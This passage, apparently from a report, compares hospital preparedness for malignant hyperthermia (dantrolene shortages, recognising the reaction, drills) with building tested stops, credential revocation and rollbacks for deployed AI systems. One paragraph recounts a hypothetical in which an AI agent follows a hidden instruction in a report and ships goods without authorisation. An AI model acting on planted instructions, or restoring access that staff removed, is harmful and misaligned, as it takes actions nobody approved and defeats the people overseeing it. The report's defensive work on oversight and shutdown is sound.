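Canada, by contrast, had too little of the drug to replace what was expiring. Hikma, one of two companies that sell the injectable form there, had a manufacturing disruption in 2025. According to *Dantrolene Sodium for Injection supply in Canada* (Health Canada, 2025), Health Canada worked with Hikma to extend one batch's expiry date from June 2025 to March 2026, and Hikma expected the shortage to end on 1 March. As that date approached, Mackenzie advised hospital pharmacies, on behalf of the Ontario Poison Centre, to keep expired vials until new ones arrived (*Dantrolene Shortage 2026*, 2026).

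The shortage lasted longer than expected. On 17 March 2026, healthproductshortages.ca's *Drug Shortage Report for DANTROLENE SODIUM FOR INJECTION, USP* (2025) still listed it as active, with an estimated end the next day. The extended batch was due to expire that month, so hospitals holding it had almost no time to replace it.

healthproductshortages.ca's *Reports for DANTROLENE SODIUM* lists seven shortages of the injectable drug in Canada since 2018. Both companies' products seem to have been short at the same time for about two weeks in the autumn of 2025. A second supplier helps, but a hospital may still be unable to buy the drug when its own stock expires.

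Australia's supply ran short at about the same time. *DANTRIUM dantrolene sodium hemiheptahydrate 20mg powder for injection vial*, a notice from the TGA, the country's medicines regulator, lists a manufacturing shortage from 12 January to 27 February 2026. The supplier released Dantrium only for emergencies, and the regulator allowed another company to import an unregistered product. A clinic trying to raise its stock from ANZCA's old minimum to the new one during those weeks would have needed 27 more vials.

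American hospitals had more alternatives in June 2024. Jensen (2024), of the University of Utah's Drug Information Service, reported that two makers of 20 mg vials had none to ship, but Ryanodex and Revonto, another 20 mg product, remained available. One of the two makers was Hikma, whose Canadian product also ran short that month, so hospitals in one country cannot always count on importing from the other.

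Ontario advised keeping expired vials, while the French order was to destroy small stocks that were still in date. Both policies make sense. French hospitals would already have Agilus, so keeping the old vials would mostly have added a risk of confusion. In Ontario, discarding expired vials might have left no dantrolene at all.

The expected end dates of the Canadian and Australian shortages have passed, but supply in Canada was still fragile in late 2026. The October recall by Knight Therapeutics, in Canada's most serious class (Type I), affected the alternative to Hikma's product. French hospitals' rule now depends on Agilus alone, so a fault in its production would affect all of them as their stocks expired.

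A hospital can partly protect itself by buying one product in batches with different expiry dates. It would then never have to replace its whole stock during a single shortage, and it would still have some usable vials if one batch were recalled. This would also avoid the confusion of keeping two forms of the drug, though a small clinic with only three or six large vials has little to divide.

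## Recognising the reaction, giving the drug and rehearsing

A full stock of dantrolene is useless until somebody suspects MH, and few theatre staff have ever seen a case. According to AORN's *Are You Ready for an MH Emergency?*, only 2 of the 24 nurses at a training session in a Nevada veterans' hospital had seen one.

### Noticing the signs

In the 2024 European guideline, Glahn and colleagues separate the early signs of MH from the later ones. At first the patient gives off more carbon dioxide and uses more oxygen than the anaesthetist can explain, and the heart beats too fast. The patient may also sweat heavily and develop blotchy skin. The jaw may clamp shut after succinylcholine, or the whole body may stiffen. High potassium, a rapid rise in temperature and dark urine usually come later. The disorder's name misleads people into expecting a high temperature among the first signs. When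 nurses writing for AORN tested their colleagues, some who thought they knew MH well made this mistake.

None of these signs is unique to MH. The guideline lists 13 other explanations, including too light an anaesthetic, a serious infection and a faulty anaesthetic machine. Keyhole surgery is another, because the surgeon inflates the abdomen with carbon dioxide and some of it enters the blood. An anaesthetist who sees a single sign will naturally suspect a common cause first. But the usual remedy for high carbon dioxide, ventilating the patient harder, also hides the reaction.

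Cho and colleagues describe this happening to a 60-year-old man at the Mayo Clinic during an operation on an artery in his neck. His exhaled carbon dioxide rose slowly early on, and the team kept it down by increasing the ventilation. They did not suspect MH until three hours after the anaesthetic began, when his carbon dioxide reached 100 mmHg (about 40 is normal) and his temperature was 40.8°C. They then stopped the trigger drugs, gave dantrolene and cooled him. Both readings returned to normal within 30 minutes, and he recovered within a day. The hospital had dantrolene, but he went without it for much of the operation because nobody had recognised the pattern. Cho and colleagues therefore advise anaesthetists to suspect MH whenever they have to keep increasing the ventilation to hold carbon dioxide steady.

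Patients who breathe for themselves can hide the rise in carbon dioxide in the same way. Another Mayo patient, aged 38, woke from hip surgery with rigid muscles and breathed more than 20 litres a minute, several times the normal amount. His exhaled level looked normal, but a blood sample showed severe acidity.

### What a thermometer adds

The North American registry provides evidence that detection matters. Among its 84 reactions from 2007 to 2012, patients with no temperature monitoring were 13.8 times as likely to die as those with core monitoring, which uses a probe deep in the body, such as in the gullet. Patients with only a skin sensor were 9.7 times as likely to die as those with core monitoring. Seven of the eight patients who died were having elective operations of low or moderate risk, and five had been healthy beforehand.

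The figure of 13.8 is very imprecise. With only eight deaths, the data are also compatible with a risk about twice as high. The comparison may also be unfair, because half of the deaths followed anaesthetics in clinics outside hospitals, which may be less likely to monitor temperature and have fewer people to help in a crisis. If some teams inserted a core probe only after they suspected MH, a patient who died quickly would also count as unmonitored, even if an earlier probe would have made no difference.

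Still, monitoring plausibly saves lives. A rising core temperature can alert a team that has explained away the carbon dioxide. A probe costs little and does little harm, so it would be worth using even if going without one only doubled the risk. *Malignant hyperthermia deaths related to inadequate temperature monitoring, 2007-2012* recommends core monitoring for every general anaesthetic lasting 30 minutes or longer. That is sensible, although the association doesn't show how many of the eight patients a probe would have saved.

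Exhaled carbon dioxide was worse at distinguishing patients who lived from those who died than any other body measurement the registry team compared. It can still be a good alarm for the start of a reaction, because it presumably rises in mild and severe reactions alike.

### From the first suspicion to the transfer

An anaesthetist who suspects MH stops the trigger drug, washes out the gas with oxygen and calls for help, and the surgeon stops or postpones the operation. Glahn and colleagues tell teams not to waste time changing the anaesthetic machine. Hamlin and Shukry recommend that hospitals using charcoal filters to trap the leftover gas keep two pairs, because the first may be saturated after an hour.

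One colleague fetches the cart, and others mix the dantrolene as soon as it arrives. Under the European guideline, the team repeats the first dose every ten minutes until the patient's temperature is falling and the carbon dioxide in arterial blood is below 6 kPa (45 mmHg) with normal ventilation. Normal ventilation matters here because hard ventilation can lower the carbon dioxide while the muscles are still producing too much. The team may give more than 10 mg/kg if the patient needs it, but should then reconsider the diagnosis.

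Meanwhile, other helpers cool the patient with two to three litres of chilled intravenous fluid and, if possible, cooling devices on the skin. They stop once the temperature drops below 38.5°C, presumably to avoid overcooling. The team also takes frequent blood samples, treats high potassium (with insulin and glucose, for example) and measures the urine. The guideline lets each hospital choose much of its drug treatment for these complications. Its drafters treated high potassium and abnormal heart rhythms quite differently from one another in their own practice, and they decided that people should not have to abandon a familiar routine during an MH crisis.

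This treatment can put a lot of fluid into the patient. Someone weighing 72 kg who receives three litres of chilled fluid and a first dose from the old vials takes in more than 3.5 litres, so the team has to track the total.

The reaction may return, so the European guideline calls for keeping the patient in intensive care or a recovery unit for at least 24 hours. The review *Malignant hyperthermia* recommends 48 to 72 hours. A surgery centre has to move the patient to a hospital for this, and MHAUS wants the centre and hospital to have a formal agreement beforehand. Hamlin and Shukry advise sending an anaesthetist in the ambulance whenever staffing allows, so the patient can keep receiving dantrolene on the way. Afterwards, a specialist laboratory should test whether the patient is susceptible.

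### When the suspicion is wrong

From 2010 to mid-2024, Mayo Clinic doctors gave injectable dantrolene to 17 patients around the time of surgery. Nine of them (53%) had MH, and all nine recovered fully. Of the other eight cases, Cho and colleagues attribute five to sepsis or organ failure and two to a reaction to other drugs, and one was never firmly diagnosed. Three of these eight patients died, all with sepsis.

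The timing of the suspicion may help distinguish patients with MH from those without it. Eight of the nine patients with MH received dantrolene during the operation or soon after. At least five of the eight without MH fell ill, or received the drug, six hours or more after surgery. Seventeen patients are too few to base a rule on, but the pattern suggests that a late fever is a reason to look more carefully for other causes.

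Dantrolene often has side effects, though seldom dangerous ones. *Complications associated with the administration of dantrolene 1987 to 2006* (2011) analysed 368 patients in the North American registry. Muscle weakness affected 21.7% of them, inflamed veins 9%, stomach upsets 4.1% and respiratory failure 3.8%. Doubling the total dose raised the risk of a complication by 29%. Some of these problems probably came from MH or an earlier illness. When the registry team left out 19 patients for that reason, muscle weakness fell to 14.6%, and the team no longer listed respiratory failure among the most frequent complications. A later registry analysis, *Update on dantrolene in the treatment of anesthetic induced MH*, found no significant change in side effects between 2007 and 2013.

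Doctors treat on suspicion because the expected benefit outweighs the harm. If half of 100 patients with suspected MH have it, and dantrolene lowers their death rate by 20 percentage points, the low end of the likely range, treating all 100 saves ten lives. At the registry's rate, about two of the 50 patients without MH would have respiratory failure, which doctors can usually manage with a ventilator.

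Treatment makes sense even when MH is much less likely than that. Suppose dantrolene killed 1 in 200 of the patients who did not need it, an invented figure that is probably too high. Giving it would prevent more deaths than it caused whenever the chance of MH was above about 2.5%. Doctors cannot realistically wait for proof, because the muscle and gene tests are done long after the crisis. But the calculation includes only the harm from the drug, and a team that is too sure of MH may also be slow to give antibiotics to a patient with sepsis.

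### The death of Gary Ash

The balance can be very different for a patient who is already overloaded with fluid. *Gary Ash*, a coroner's report by Persaud (2024) on a death in East London, describes a 62-year-old man who had a general anaesthetic for bowel investigations on 24 June 2019. Soon afterwards he developed signs that an expert later identified as serotonin syndrome. His doctors did not recognise it and thought mainly of neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a reaction to antipsychotic and similar drugs that also causes fever and stiff muscles.

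Ash was sweating heavily, so the critical care team gave him large amounts of fluid, but they did not reduce it when the sweating eased and he was passing little urine. By 12.30 the next day he had taken in 4.9 litres more than he had lost. Staff recorded the figure but did not act on it, although his oxygen level had been falling that morning. He then received dantrolene, which added more fluid, and his heart stopped during the infusion. Persaud considered fluid in the lungs and the resulting lack of oxygen the likely cause. Ash died that day.

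SALG's *Misdiagnosis of Malignant Hyperpyrexia* presents the case as one of mistaken MH, using an older name for the disorder. But the coroner's report gives neuroleptic malignant syndrome as the working diagnosis, so this was probably not strictly a false alarm for MH. Doctors often use dantrolene for neuroleptic malignant syndrome, although it is not licensed for it. *Intravenous dantrolene in hypermetabolic syndromes* counted 304 patients who received the injectable drug in American veterans' hospitals over ten years. Of these, 108 had neuroleptic malignant syndrome and only 13 had MH. About 20% of the 108 died, compared with 7% of patients with the syndrome who did not receive dantrolene. The untreated patients may have been less ill, so the difference does not show that the drug did harm, but it does not suggest any benefit either.

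It is unclear how much dantrolene contributed to Ash's death. SALG calculates that a first dose of the old product for an 80 kg patient contained 600 ml of water and 30 g of mannitol. The water is only about an eighth of the 4.9 litres he had already retained, but mannitol also draws water into the blood. The inquest's formal conclusion attributes his death to the original drug reaction and the excess fluid, and does not mention dantrolene. But Persaud listed dantrolene's role in causing fluid in the lungs among the gaps in doctors' knowledge.

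The Royal College of Anaesthetists, Association of Anaesthetists and Faculty of Intensive Care Medicine (2024) replied that specialists learn about both syndromes in training, though many will never treat either. They promised to publicise the lessons of the case. Their letter did not discuss dantrolene or fluid overload, which SALG addressed later.

### What inspectors found

American inspectors have repeatedly found hospitals that stocked dantrolene but whose staff could not get it to a patient in time. During the inspection at Loma Linda, the surgery centre ran a mock MH emergency and took 33 minutes to obtain the full amount of dantrolene, according to Becker's ASC. MHAUS recommended five minutes at the time. AORN's *Stay on Guard Against Malignant Hyperthermia* reports that federal inspectors cited various hospitals for poor training, including cases where staff could not find dantrolene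 quickly enough.

A more recent inspection shows how a plan can fail without anyone noticing. In June 2024, inspectors visited a small hospital in Butler, Missouri, that said it followed MHAUS's guidelines. It had one large vial of dantrolene in the emergency department and one in the operating area, instead of the three that MHAUS recommends. The emergency department's supervisor said staff would fetch more from the pharmacy if needed, but the pharmacy had none. When the inspectors asked theatre staff to gather the other MH supplies, the staff could not find the charcoal filters.

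The two vials held 500 mg, enough to give most adults two full doses, so the missing vial was perhaps less worrying than the belief that the pharmacy had more. A stock count would have revealed the shortage, as would a drill in which somebody walked to the pharmacy.

In February 2025, inspectors at a hospital in Geneva, Alabama, also found two vials instead of three. The next day they watched an anaesthetist there give a patient succinylcholine.

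Inspection reports describe failures, so they cannot show what share of hospitals is unprepared. *Development of a malignant hyperthermia protocol* gives a slightly better idea, because it covers visits to every operating department in one Canadian region. At those 11 hospitals, most of the staff interviewed had never treated MH and did not know how to mix dantrolene.

### What makes a good drill

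A drill should test the practical arrangements more than medical skill. Hamlin and Shukry suggest skipping the insertion of lines and catheters and concentrating on who fetches the cart, mixes the drug, gets the ice and rings the hotline. Each person should learn several of these jobs, because the person who usually does one may be away. The plan also has to cover a reaction at night, and a surgery centre should rehearse transferring the patient.

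Staff should practise mixing real dantrolene, using expired vials. *Malignant hyperthermia*, a teaching case from the University of Toledo, cites simulations in which up to 45% of providers mixed the drug incorrectly. In *Stay on Guard*, nurses prepared three or four expired vials and found it harder than their colleagues had expected. They concluded that mixing takes at least two people, preferably more. They also warned against practising with powdered drink mix, because it dissolves too easily.

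The Nevada hospital used an orange drink mix as pretend dantrolene, but its drill was otherwise unusually realistic. One colleague lay on the operating table as the patient. Another played the hotline specialist, with a mobile number stuck over the hotline's real number on the cart. Organisers drew names to choose the nurses and timed each step. On average, the cart arrived 3.67 minutes after the first signs, and the patient received the pretend drug after 8.6 minutes, within the hospital's ten-minute goal.

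Those times are probably close to the best the hospital could achieve, because the drill took place in an hour set aside for training, anaesthetists were excused from their usual meetings, and nobody had to shake a vial that was slow to dissolve. In AORN's *Best Practices for MH Crisis Response*, Stacey Watt, the president of MHAUS, says surprise drills often produce the best results because they show how staff would really respond. Hamlin and Shukry suggest alternating announced and unannounced drills. It also makes sense to hold some drills in the recovery room. One of the *Stay on Guard* nurses had experienced a real case in which the reaction began as surgery was ending, and the team finished quickly and moved the patient there to get more help.

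After a drill, the team should discuss what went wrong, without blaming anyone, and correct it. AORN's *Get the Most Out of Your Malignant Hyperthermia Drills* reports that people learned less with 30 colleagues packed into the operating room, so the organisers reduced the group.

### Whether drills work

Drills improve what staff know, at least for a while. In *Stay on Guard*, the average test score rose from 46.6% before the simulation to 80% after it. The nurses' ratings of their own knowledge and ability rose even more, from 28% to 88%, so a hospital should not treat confidence as proof of skill. In *High-Fidelity Simulation Training for Nurse Anesthetists Managing Malignant Hyperthermia*, knowledge was still above its starting level three months later.

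Speed matters more to patients than test scores. Fielden and colleagues ran drills over five days in a 14-room operating suite and its recovery unit, giving staff immediate feedback. Teams became significantly faster at giving dantrolene and starting to cool the patient. However, staff are likely to be faster at a task they have just practised, and the result does not show how they would perform a year later.

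Written instructions also help. In *Evaluation of anesthesiology residents in the diagnosis and control of malignant hyperthermia*, Neville, de Almeida and colleagues (2025) put 15 pairs of trainee anaesthetists through a simulated reaction a week after a two-hour class. Pairs with a poster or a phone app averaged 83 out of 95 for technical skill, compared with 74 for pairs with neither. Nearly everyone did well on giving dantrolene. The pairs without instructions did worse mainly on ventilation and cooling, which suggests that people remember the antidote but forget some of the other steps. With five pairs in each group, the difference only just reached statistical significance. But in simulations of operating-theatre emergencies more generally, teams missed 6% of life-saving steps with a checklist and 23% without one.

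None of these studies measured deaths or complications in real patients, and a hospital that sees one reaction a decade could not measure them alone. The studies also don't establish how often to hold drills. MHAUS recommends once a year, Hamlin and Shukry's hospital holds them every six months, and the Canadian protocol calls for one every quarter. A hospital could choose its own interval by timing an unannounced drill and holding the next one sooner if the first dose takes more than ten minutes.

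## Building a tested stop and rollback for a deployed AI system

A hospital can buy dantrolene ready-made, but a deployer has to build its own stop for an AI system, because the deployer chose which accounts and equipment to connect to the model. Early guidance addressed developers instead. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) recommends that companies making the most advanced models correct them after release in four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. According to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), the proposed corrections ranged from restrictions on particular users to a complete shutdown.

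Newer guidance covers deployers too. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out advice from NIST, the US standards agency, on all kinds of computer security incidents. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) and the *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute extend such advice to AI. Like the rules on dantrolene stocks, this guidance is based on experience and expert judgement rather than trials.

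Suppose the prescription assistant sends the pharmacy 400 orders a day, 40 of them for patients with weak kidneys. A new version of the model gets the dose wrong in eight of those 40.

### Listing everything the system can do

The hospital should start by listing every place where the assistant can act. Besides sending orders to the pharmacy, it may be able to message patients or add notes to their files. The list should include any software that acts on its output without a human check, such as a machine that fills pill boxes. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *When the Playbook Breaks*, recommend mapping these paths in advance, because after a failure investigators need to know what the system could have reached as well as what it did.

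The permissions that the hospital's systems currently grant are a more reliable source for the list of connections than design documents, since staff add connections and forget to record them. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, suggests picking a service account (one used by a program rather than a person) at random and finding out what it has done in the last 90 days and what it can reach. Staff should time this search, because one that takes a day is too slow for an emergency.

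### A stop outside the system's own permissions

The AI Safety Institute recommends a separate control interface with higher privileges, which keeps working when the AI system misbehaves. A stop button inside the assistant's window might freeze along with the assistant. If the assistant's account could change permissions, a mistaken or malicious instruction might lead the assistant to restore access that staff had just removed. The hospital could put its stop in the pharmacy's ordering system, where a pharmacist can block all orders from the assistant's account. The water plant could use a physical switch between the computer and the pumps.

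Staff also have to choose how much to stop. Agent Kill Switch, a product from the software company MuleSoft, can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Meghnagi and colleagues favour graded measures like these because a full shutdown may be safest but costly. They want teams to be able to remove an agent's access to one connected system within minutes.

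A narrow stop works only if staff know which part is at fault. If the pharmacist blocks orders for one antibiotic while the assistant is getting the dose wrong for every drug the kidneys clear, patients remain in danger. Where the fallback is safe, it makes sense to stop everything and reopen parts as the cause becomes clearer, much as an anaesthetist turns off the gas before confirming MH. The water plant has more reason to prepare narrow stops, because halting all its pumps could be dangerous.

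Software can also trigger the stop, for instance when the assistant orders more than a set maximum dose. Nelson and colleagues suggest automating some of these actions but want staff to be able to take them by hand too. Axios reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has responders pause suspicious activity by its AI agents unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, so they must pause it even if they are still unsure.

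### Credentials and waiting jobs

Blocking orders at the pharmacy leaves the assistant's other connections open. Programs prove their identity with credentials, such as passwords and digital keys. Some keys stay valid after an administrator closes the account that obtained them, so the IT staff should cancel every credential the assistant holds. This is much easier if the assistant shares none of them. If it uses the same key as the pharmacy's label printer, cancelling the key stops both, and staff will hesitate to do it. SANS asks organisations when they last actually replaced all their credentials. Replacing them can reveal such sharing before an emergency.

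Some orders will already be in the pharmacy's queue when the system is stopped, and they may still go through. The hospital should hold them rather than delete them, because most are correct and some patients need their drugs that night. If the system is ordering wrong doses, the hospital should stop it before copying evidence, although the Coalition for Secure AI advises copying evidence before containing an incident. Holding the queue preserves the faulty orders until they can be copied.

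### A version to return to

A known-good version consists of the model, the prompts (the deployer's written instructions to it), the tools it can use and the settings. The hospital should save and restore these as a set, because an old part may not work with a new one. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has removed temperature, a setting that affects how much a model's answers vary, from the interface version dated 21 October 2026. Requests to that version that include the setting now return an error, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. If a hospital restored last year's settings but kept the new interface, its system could fail to produce prescriptions.

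Teams at Google roll back before they investigate, as Hilton explained in *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (2017). Engineers often prefer to write a quick correction, but Hilton had seen hurried corrections fail or make things worse. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* page still lists this advice. With an AI system, the quick correction would probably be to add a line about patients with weak kidneys to the prompt. Meghnagi and colleagues warn that such changes can alter a system's behaviour in seemingly unrelated areas, so the new line might change doses that had been right.

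Changes to stored data can block a rollback. Suppose the new assistant records kidney function in a field that the old one cannot handle. Hilton recommends first releasing a version that differs from the old one only in that it can handle the new field. The team then changes the records, and after that releases the version with the new features. If that version fails, the team can go back one step without changing the records.

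Hilton also tells teams that have not rolled back for a few weeks to do it on purpose, while the current version is working well. With AI, checking the restored version takes many test cases, because the same model may answer the same question differently each time. If a version gets 1 in 20 kidney doses wrong, there is an 8% chance that 50 test cases will all come out right. If it gets 1 in 100 wrong, the chance is about 60%, and the hospital would need roughly 300 cases to bring that chance down to 5%. Nelson and colleagues add that staff should check the saved copy for corruption or tampering before using it.

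Releasing a new version in stages leaves fewer errors to correct if the version is faulty. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, an update makes a service fail on 20% of requests, but only 5% of traffic goes to the new version, so the overall failure rate is 1%. The hospital could try a new model first on wards that produce 5% of its orders. There would then be one wrong dose every two or three days instead of eight a day.

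A small trial is also more likely to miss the fault. In three days those wards would have about six patients with weak kidneys, and there is a 26% chance that all six would get the right dose. The hospital would do better to run the trial for longer or include the kidney ward.

### Working without the system and repairing what it did

If each of the 400 prescriptions takes a doctor three extra minutes, stopping the assistant adds 20 hours of work a day. The hospital needs to decide beforehand which prescriptions come first and which doctors it can call in. Nelson and colleagues recommend coordinating the incident plan with the plan for keeping services running. The AI Safety Institute suggests switching to an alternative model, which would spare the doctors the extra work, but the hospital would have to test that model as thoroughly as the first and keep its prompts up to date. At the water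 plant, the simple controller has to take over the moment the operators disconnect the model.

Repair depends on logs. Meghnagi and colleagues want deployers to keep the prompts, the outputs, the actions the system took and the identity of the person or program behind each one. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man warns that it can be hard to prove what happened without such logs. Investigators cannot rely on running the model again, because it may not repeat the error. The logs contain patients' data, so the hospital must limit access to them and eventually delete them, but it should keep them longer than a fault is likely to go unnoticed.

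The hospital can easily cancel an order the pharmacy has not yet filled, but a patient who has already swallowed the dose needs a doctor. The hospital must also correct its records before restarting the assistant, because even a known-good version might copy a wrong dose that the faulty version left there. For AI systems that store memories of past conversations, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends resetting the memory.

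### Who may order the stop

Nelson and colleagues say that an incident policy should state which roles have the authority to disconnect or shut down systems. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample plan, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and lawyers are consulted. That may suit a company during office hours, but a hospital could lose an hour trying to reach a lawyer at night.

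The AI Safety Institute describes a hypothetical case in which an AI agent that plans a company's production reads a report containing a hidden instruction and ships goods in the middle of the night without authorisation. Staff notice only after the goods have gone. The developer then maintains that the model is normal, while the provider blames an unexpected command. The institute proposes using another AI to check the logs and block the order. This AI could act faster than a person but might miss the problem, so the company would still need somebody on duty with the power to stop the agent.

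In the hospital, that person could be the duty pharmacist, who is there all night and sees the orders. The pharmacist should be able to stop the assistant without asking anyone, since a mistaken stop only takes up some hours of doctors' time. A mistaken restart could harm patients, so restarting should require agreement from the IT department and a senior doctor. Staff must also trust that nobody will blame them for a false alarm. According to Hilton, nobody at Google treats a request for a rollback as an attack on the team that released the software.

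### What the deployer can do alone

The deployer controls the connections between its own systems and the model wherever the model runs, but control over the model itself depends on who holds it.

| Action | Hosted model | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the model off from the site's systems | Deployer | Deployer |
| Hold waiting jobs and reverse past actions | Deployer | Deployer |
| Restore earlier prompts, tools and settings | Deployer, if it kept its own copies | Deployer |
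| Restore an earlier model | Deployer, while the provider still offers it | Deployer, if it kept a working copy |
| Correct a fault inside the model | Developer | Developer, or a deployer with the skill to retrain it |
| Withdraw a faulty model from every site | Provider | Each deployer for itself |

Nelson and colleagues recommend that contracts define this division, including whether a provider may deactivate a service on its own authority to contain an incident. The hospital would want to know this in advance, since its doctors might have to take over without warning.

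### How long providers keep old models

A hosted model has something like an expiry date. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months' for a specialised variant, but notice for a preview model can be as little as two weeks. It can shorten any of these periods if safety or compliance requires it. The version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025 shuts down on 11 December 2026, about 16 months later.

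Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, and every retirement date it announced in 2026 came with 60 to 62 days' notice. An earlier version of its *Model Deprecations* page gave a minimum of six months, so a deployer cannot assume that the terms will stay the same after it chooses a model. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, and requests to it now fail. A hospital that relied on it as its known-good version would have had two months to test another.

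Buying through an intermediary can shorten the time further. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* scheduled Claude Opus 4's removal from the company's data platform for 1 May, more than six weeks before Anthropic retired the model. Snowflake also dropped two OpenAI models whose files anyone can download, so a deployer with its own copy could have kept running them.

The hospital should also choose a model name that refers to one fixed version. OpenAI regularly points the name "chat-latest" to a newer model, most recently on 24 November 2026 according to its *Changelog*. If a hospital used that name, the doses could change even though the hospital had altered nothing, and restoring its own settings would not bring back the earlier model.

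Prompts need the same care. OpenAI scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move the prompt text into their own software.

OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, and Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available on request after retiring it in January 2026. The provider decides whether to grant such an exception, so a deployer that depends on one should get it in writing well before the shutdown date. The deployer can also have a program check OpenAI's published shutdown dates, and can begin testing a replacement when the first notice appears.

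The water plant has no such deadline, since nobody can withdraw a model from its disk, but its operators must do the maintenance themselves. They must keep the old model and the software that runs it, and load both after every computer upgrade. They must also look for warnings about faults, because a developer that does not know the plant exists cannot send them any.

### The prescription assistant on a Wednesday night

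Suppose the hospital moves every ward to the new model on a Monday morning because the provider will retire the old one in six weeks. At 10 p.m. on Wednesday, the duty pharmacist sees full doses ordered for two patients with failing kidneys. By then the assistant has sent about 1,000 orders. About 100 of them are for patients with weak kidneys, and about 20 of those are wrong.

The pharmacist does not need to know the cause. She blocks the assistant's account in the ordering system, submits a test order from that account to make sure the system refuses it, and holds the orders still waiting. Then she rings the wards, where doctors start writing urgent prescriptions themselves. She also rings the on-call IT technician, who cancels the assistant's credentials. The hospital can do all this without help from the provider.

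During the night, pharmacists use the logs to find the 100 patients, beginning with those on the most dangerous drugs. They cancel the wrong orders that nobody has acted on yet. Doctors examine the patients who have already had a wrong dose, and staff correct the records.

On Thursday the IT department restores the old model with its own prompts, tools and settings, and runs the test cases. If the old model passes, the assistant goes back to one ward and later to the others. The hospital then has less than six weeks to get a corrected model from the provider or choose a different one. If the provider had already retired the old model, the hospital could not have rolled back. Doctors would have had to keep writing the prescriptions, or at least those for patients with weak kidneys, until another model passed.

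### A timed drill

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly exercises in which staff talk through an incident, along with practical drills that measure response times. Staff can discover in a discussion that nobody knows who may order the stop, but they need a practical drill to find out that the pharmacist's password does not open the control that blocks the account.

To test detection, an organiser could add an invented patient with weak kidneys to the ordering system and submit a dose that is too high, after making sure the pharmacy cannot dispense it. The staff on duty should not know when this will happen. The organiser then records when someone reports the order, when an authorised person decides to stop the assistant, and when the ordering system first refuses a test order. The invented times below show how to read the results.

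| Interval | Begins | Ends | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The wrong order arrives | A member of staff reports it | 90 minutes |
| Decision | Somebody reports it | An authorised person orders the stop | 20 minutes |
| Stop | The order to stop | The ordering system refuses a test order | 10 minutes |
| Recovery by hand | The refusal | Doctors are writing all urgent prescriptions | 30 minutes |
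| Recovery of the assistant | The refusal | The known-good version passes its tests | 6 hours |

In the two hours before the stop takes effect, the assistant would send about 33 more orders. An instant stop would prevent only about three of them, while halving the detection time would prevent 12 or 13. This hospital should therefore spend its money on detecting errors, perhaps with an automatic check of doses against kidney function, before it buys a faster switch. Detection may well be slower in practice than in a drill, because a single dose that is obviously too high is easier to spot than a pattern of slightly wrong ones. In the Wednesday case, detection took more than two and a half days.

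The drill should include stopping the live assistant, because a test copy may have different permissions and cutting it off proves little about the live one. The hospital could do this at a quiet hour, with extra doctors on hand, and restore the known-good version before starting the assistant again. Nelson and colleagues also recommend exercises with suppliers, which for the hospital could mean ringing the provider's support line at night to see how long it takes to reach somebody who can confirm that the older model is still available.

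No study has established how often to hold such drills. Hilton's interval of a few weeks for a rollback and the coalition's three months for an exercise are both shorter than the year that MHAUS recommends between dantrolene drills. Shorter intervals make some sense for AI systems, because a deployer may change its model, prompts or connections every month, while an operating theatre changes slowly. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues report in *AI in SRE* that AI is speeding up software changes and that the usual operational responses increasingly fail to keep up. A deployer should therefore also repeat the relevant part of the drill whenever it changes the model or gives the system a new way to act.

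## What past rollbacks and shutdowns show

The organiser of a drill records when each step begins and ends, but after a real failure the times have to come from whoever investigated it, and few organisations publish them. Three failures of ordinary software and three of AI systems are documented well enough to reconstruct at least part of the timeline. Ordinary software is relevant because engineers stop and restore it much as they do AI systems, and its failures are better documented.

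### A rollback that spread the fault

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated. According to its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble began when Knight updated its order router, the program that sends customers' orders to the exchanges. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers.

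The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares bought or sold, so that it could stop when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the code and did not test Power Peg again. The new code then reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders with this marker reached the eighth server, it kept sending small orders even after the customers' orders were complete.

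The market opened at 9:30 a.m., and in about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Senior staff saw a large holding of shares build up at the open, but they could not quickly tell where it came from. Knight had no procedure for halting the router, so its technicians looked for the cause while the orders kept going out. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, but Power Peg was still on those servers too, so they began to fail in the same way. The SEC does not say how much this added to the loss. If customers' orders were spread evenly across the servers, eight faulty servers would have sent wrong orders eight times as fast as one.

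Removing the new code didn't restore a known-good version, because nobody had tested the old code with the orders it was now receiving. Disconnecting the router would have been much safer. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so if the loss grew steadily, stopping at 9:40 would have saved more than $350 million. One of Knight's trading groups already had a system that automatically shut down some strategies when they lost too much money. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't connected to the router.

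Knight also had an earlier chance to prevent the losses. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million because of a rehearsal. In October 2011, it tested its disaster recovery plan over a weekend, and on Monday morning one trading desk was still using the test data to quote prices. A hospital that adds an invented patient to its ordering system for a drill should therefore have somebody check afterwards that the patient's record has been removed.

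### Faults that only the supplier could withdraw

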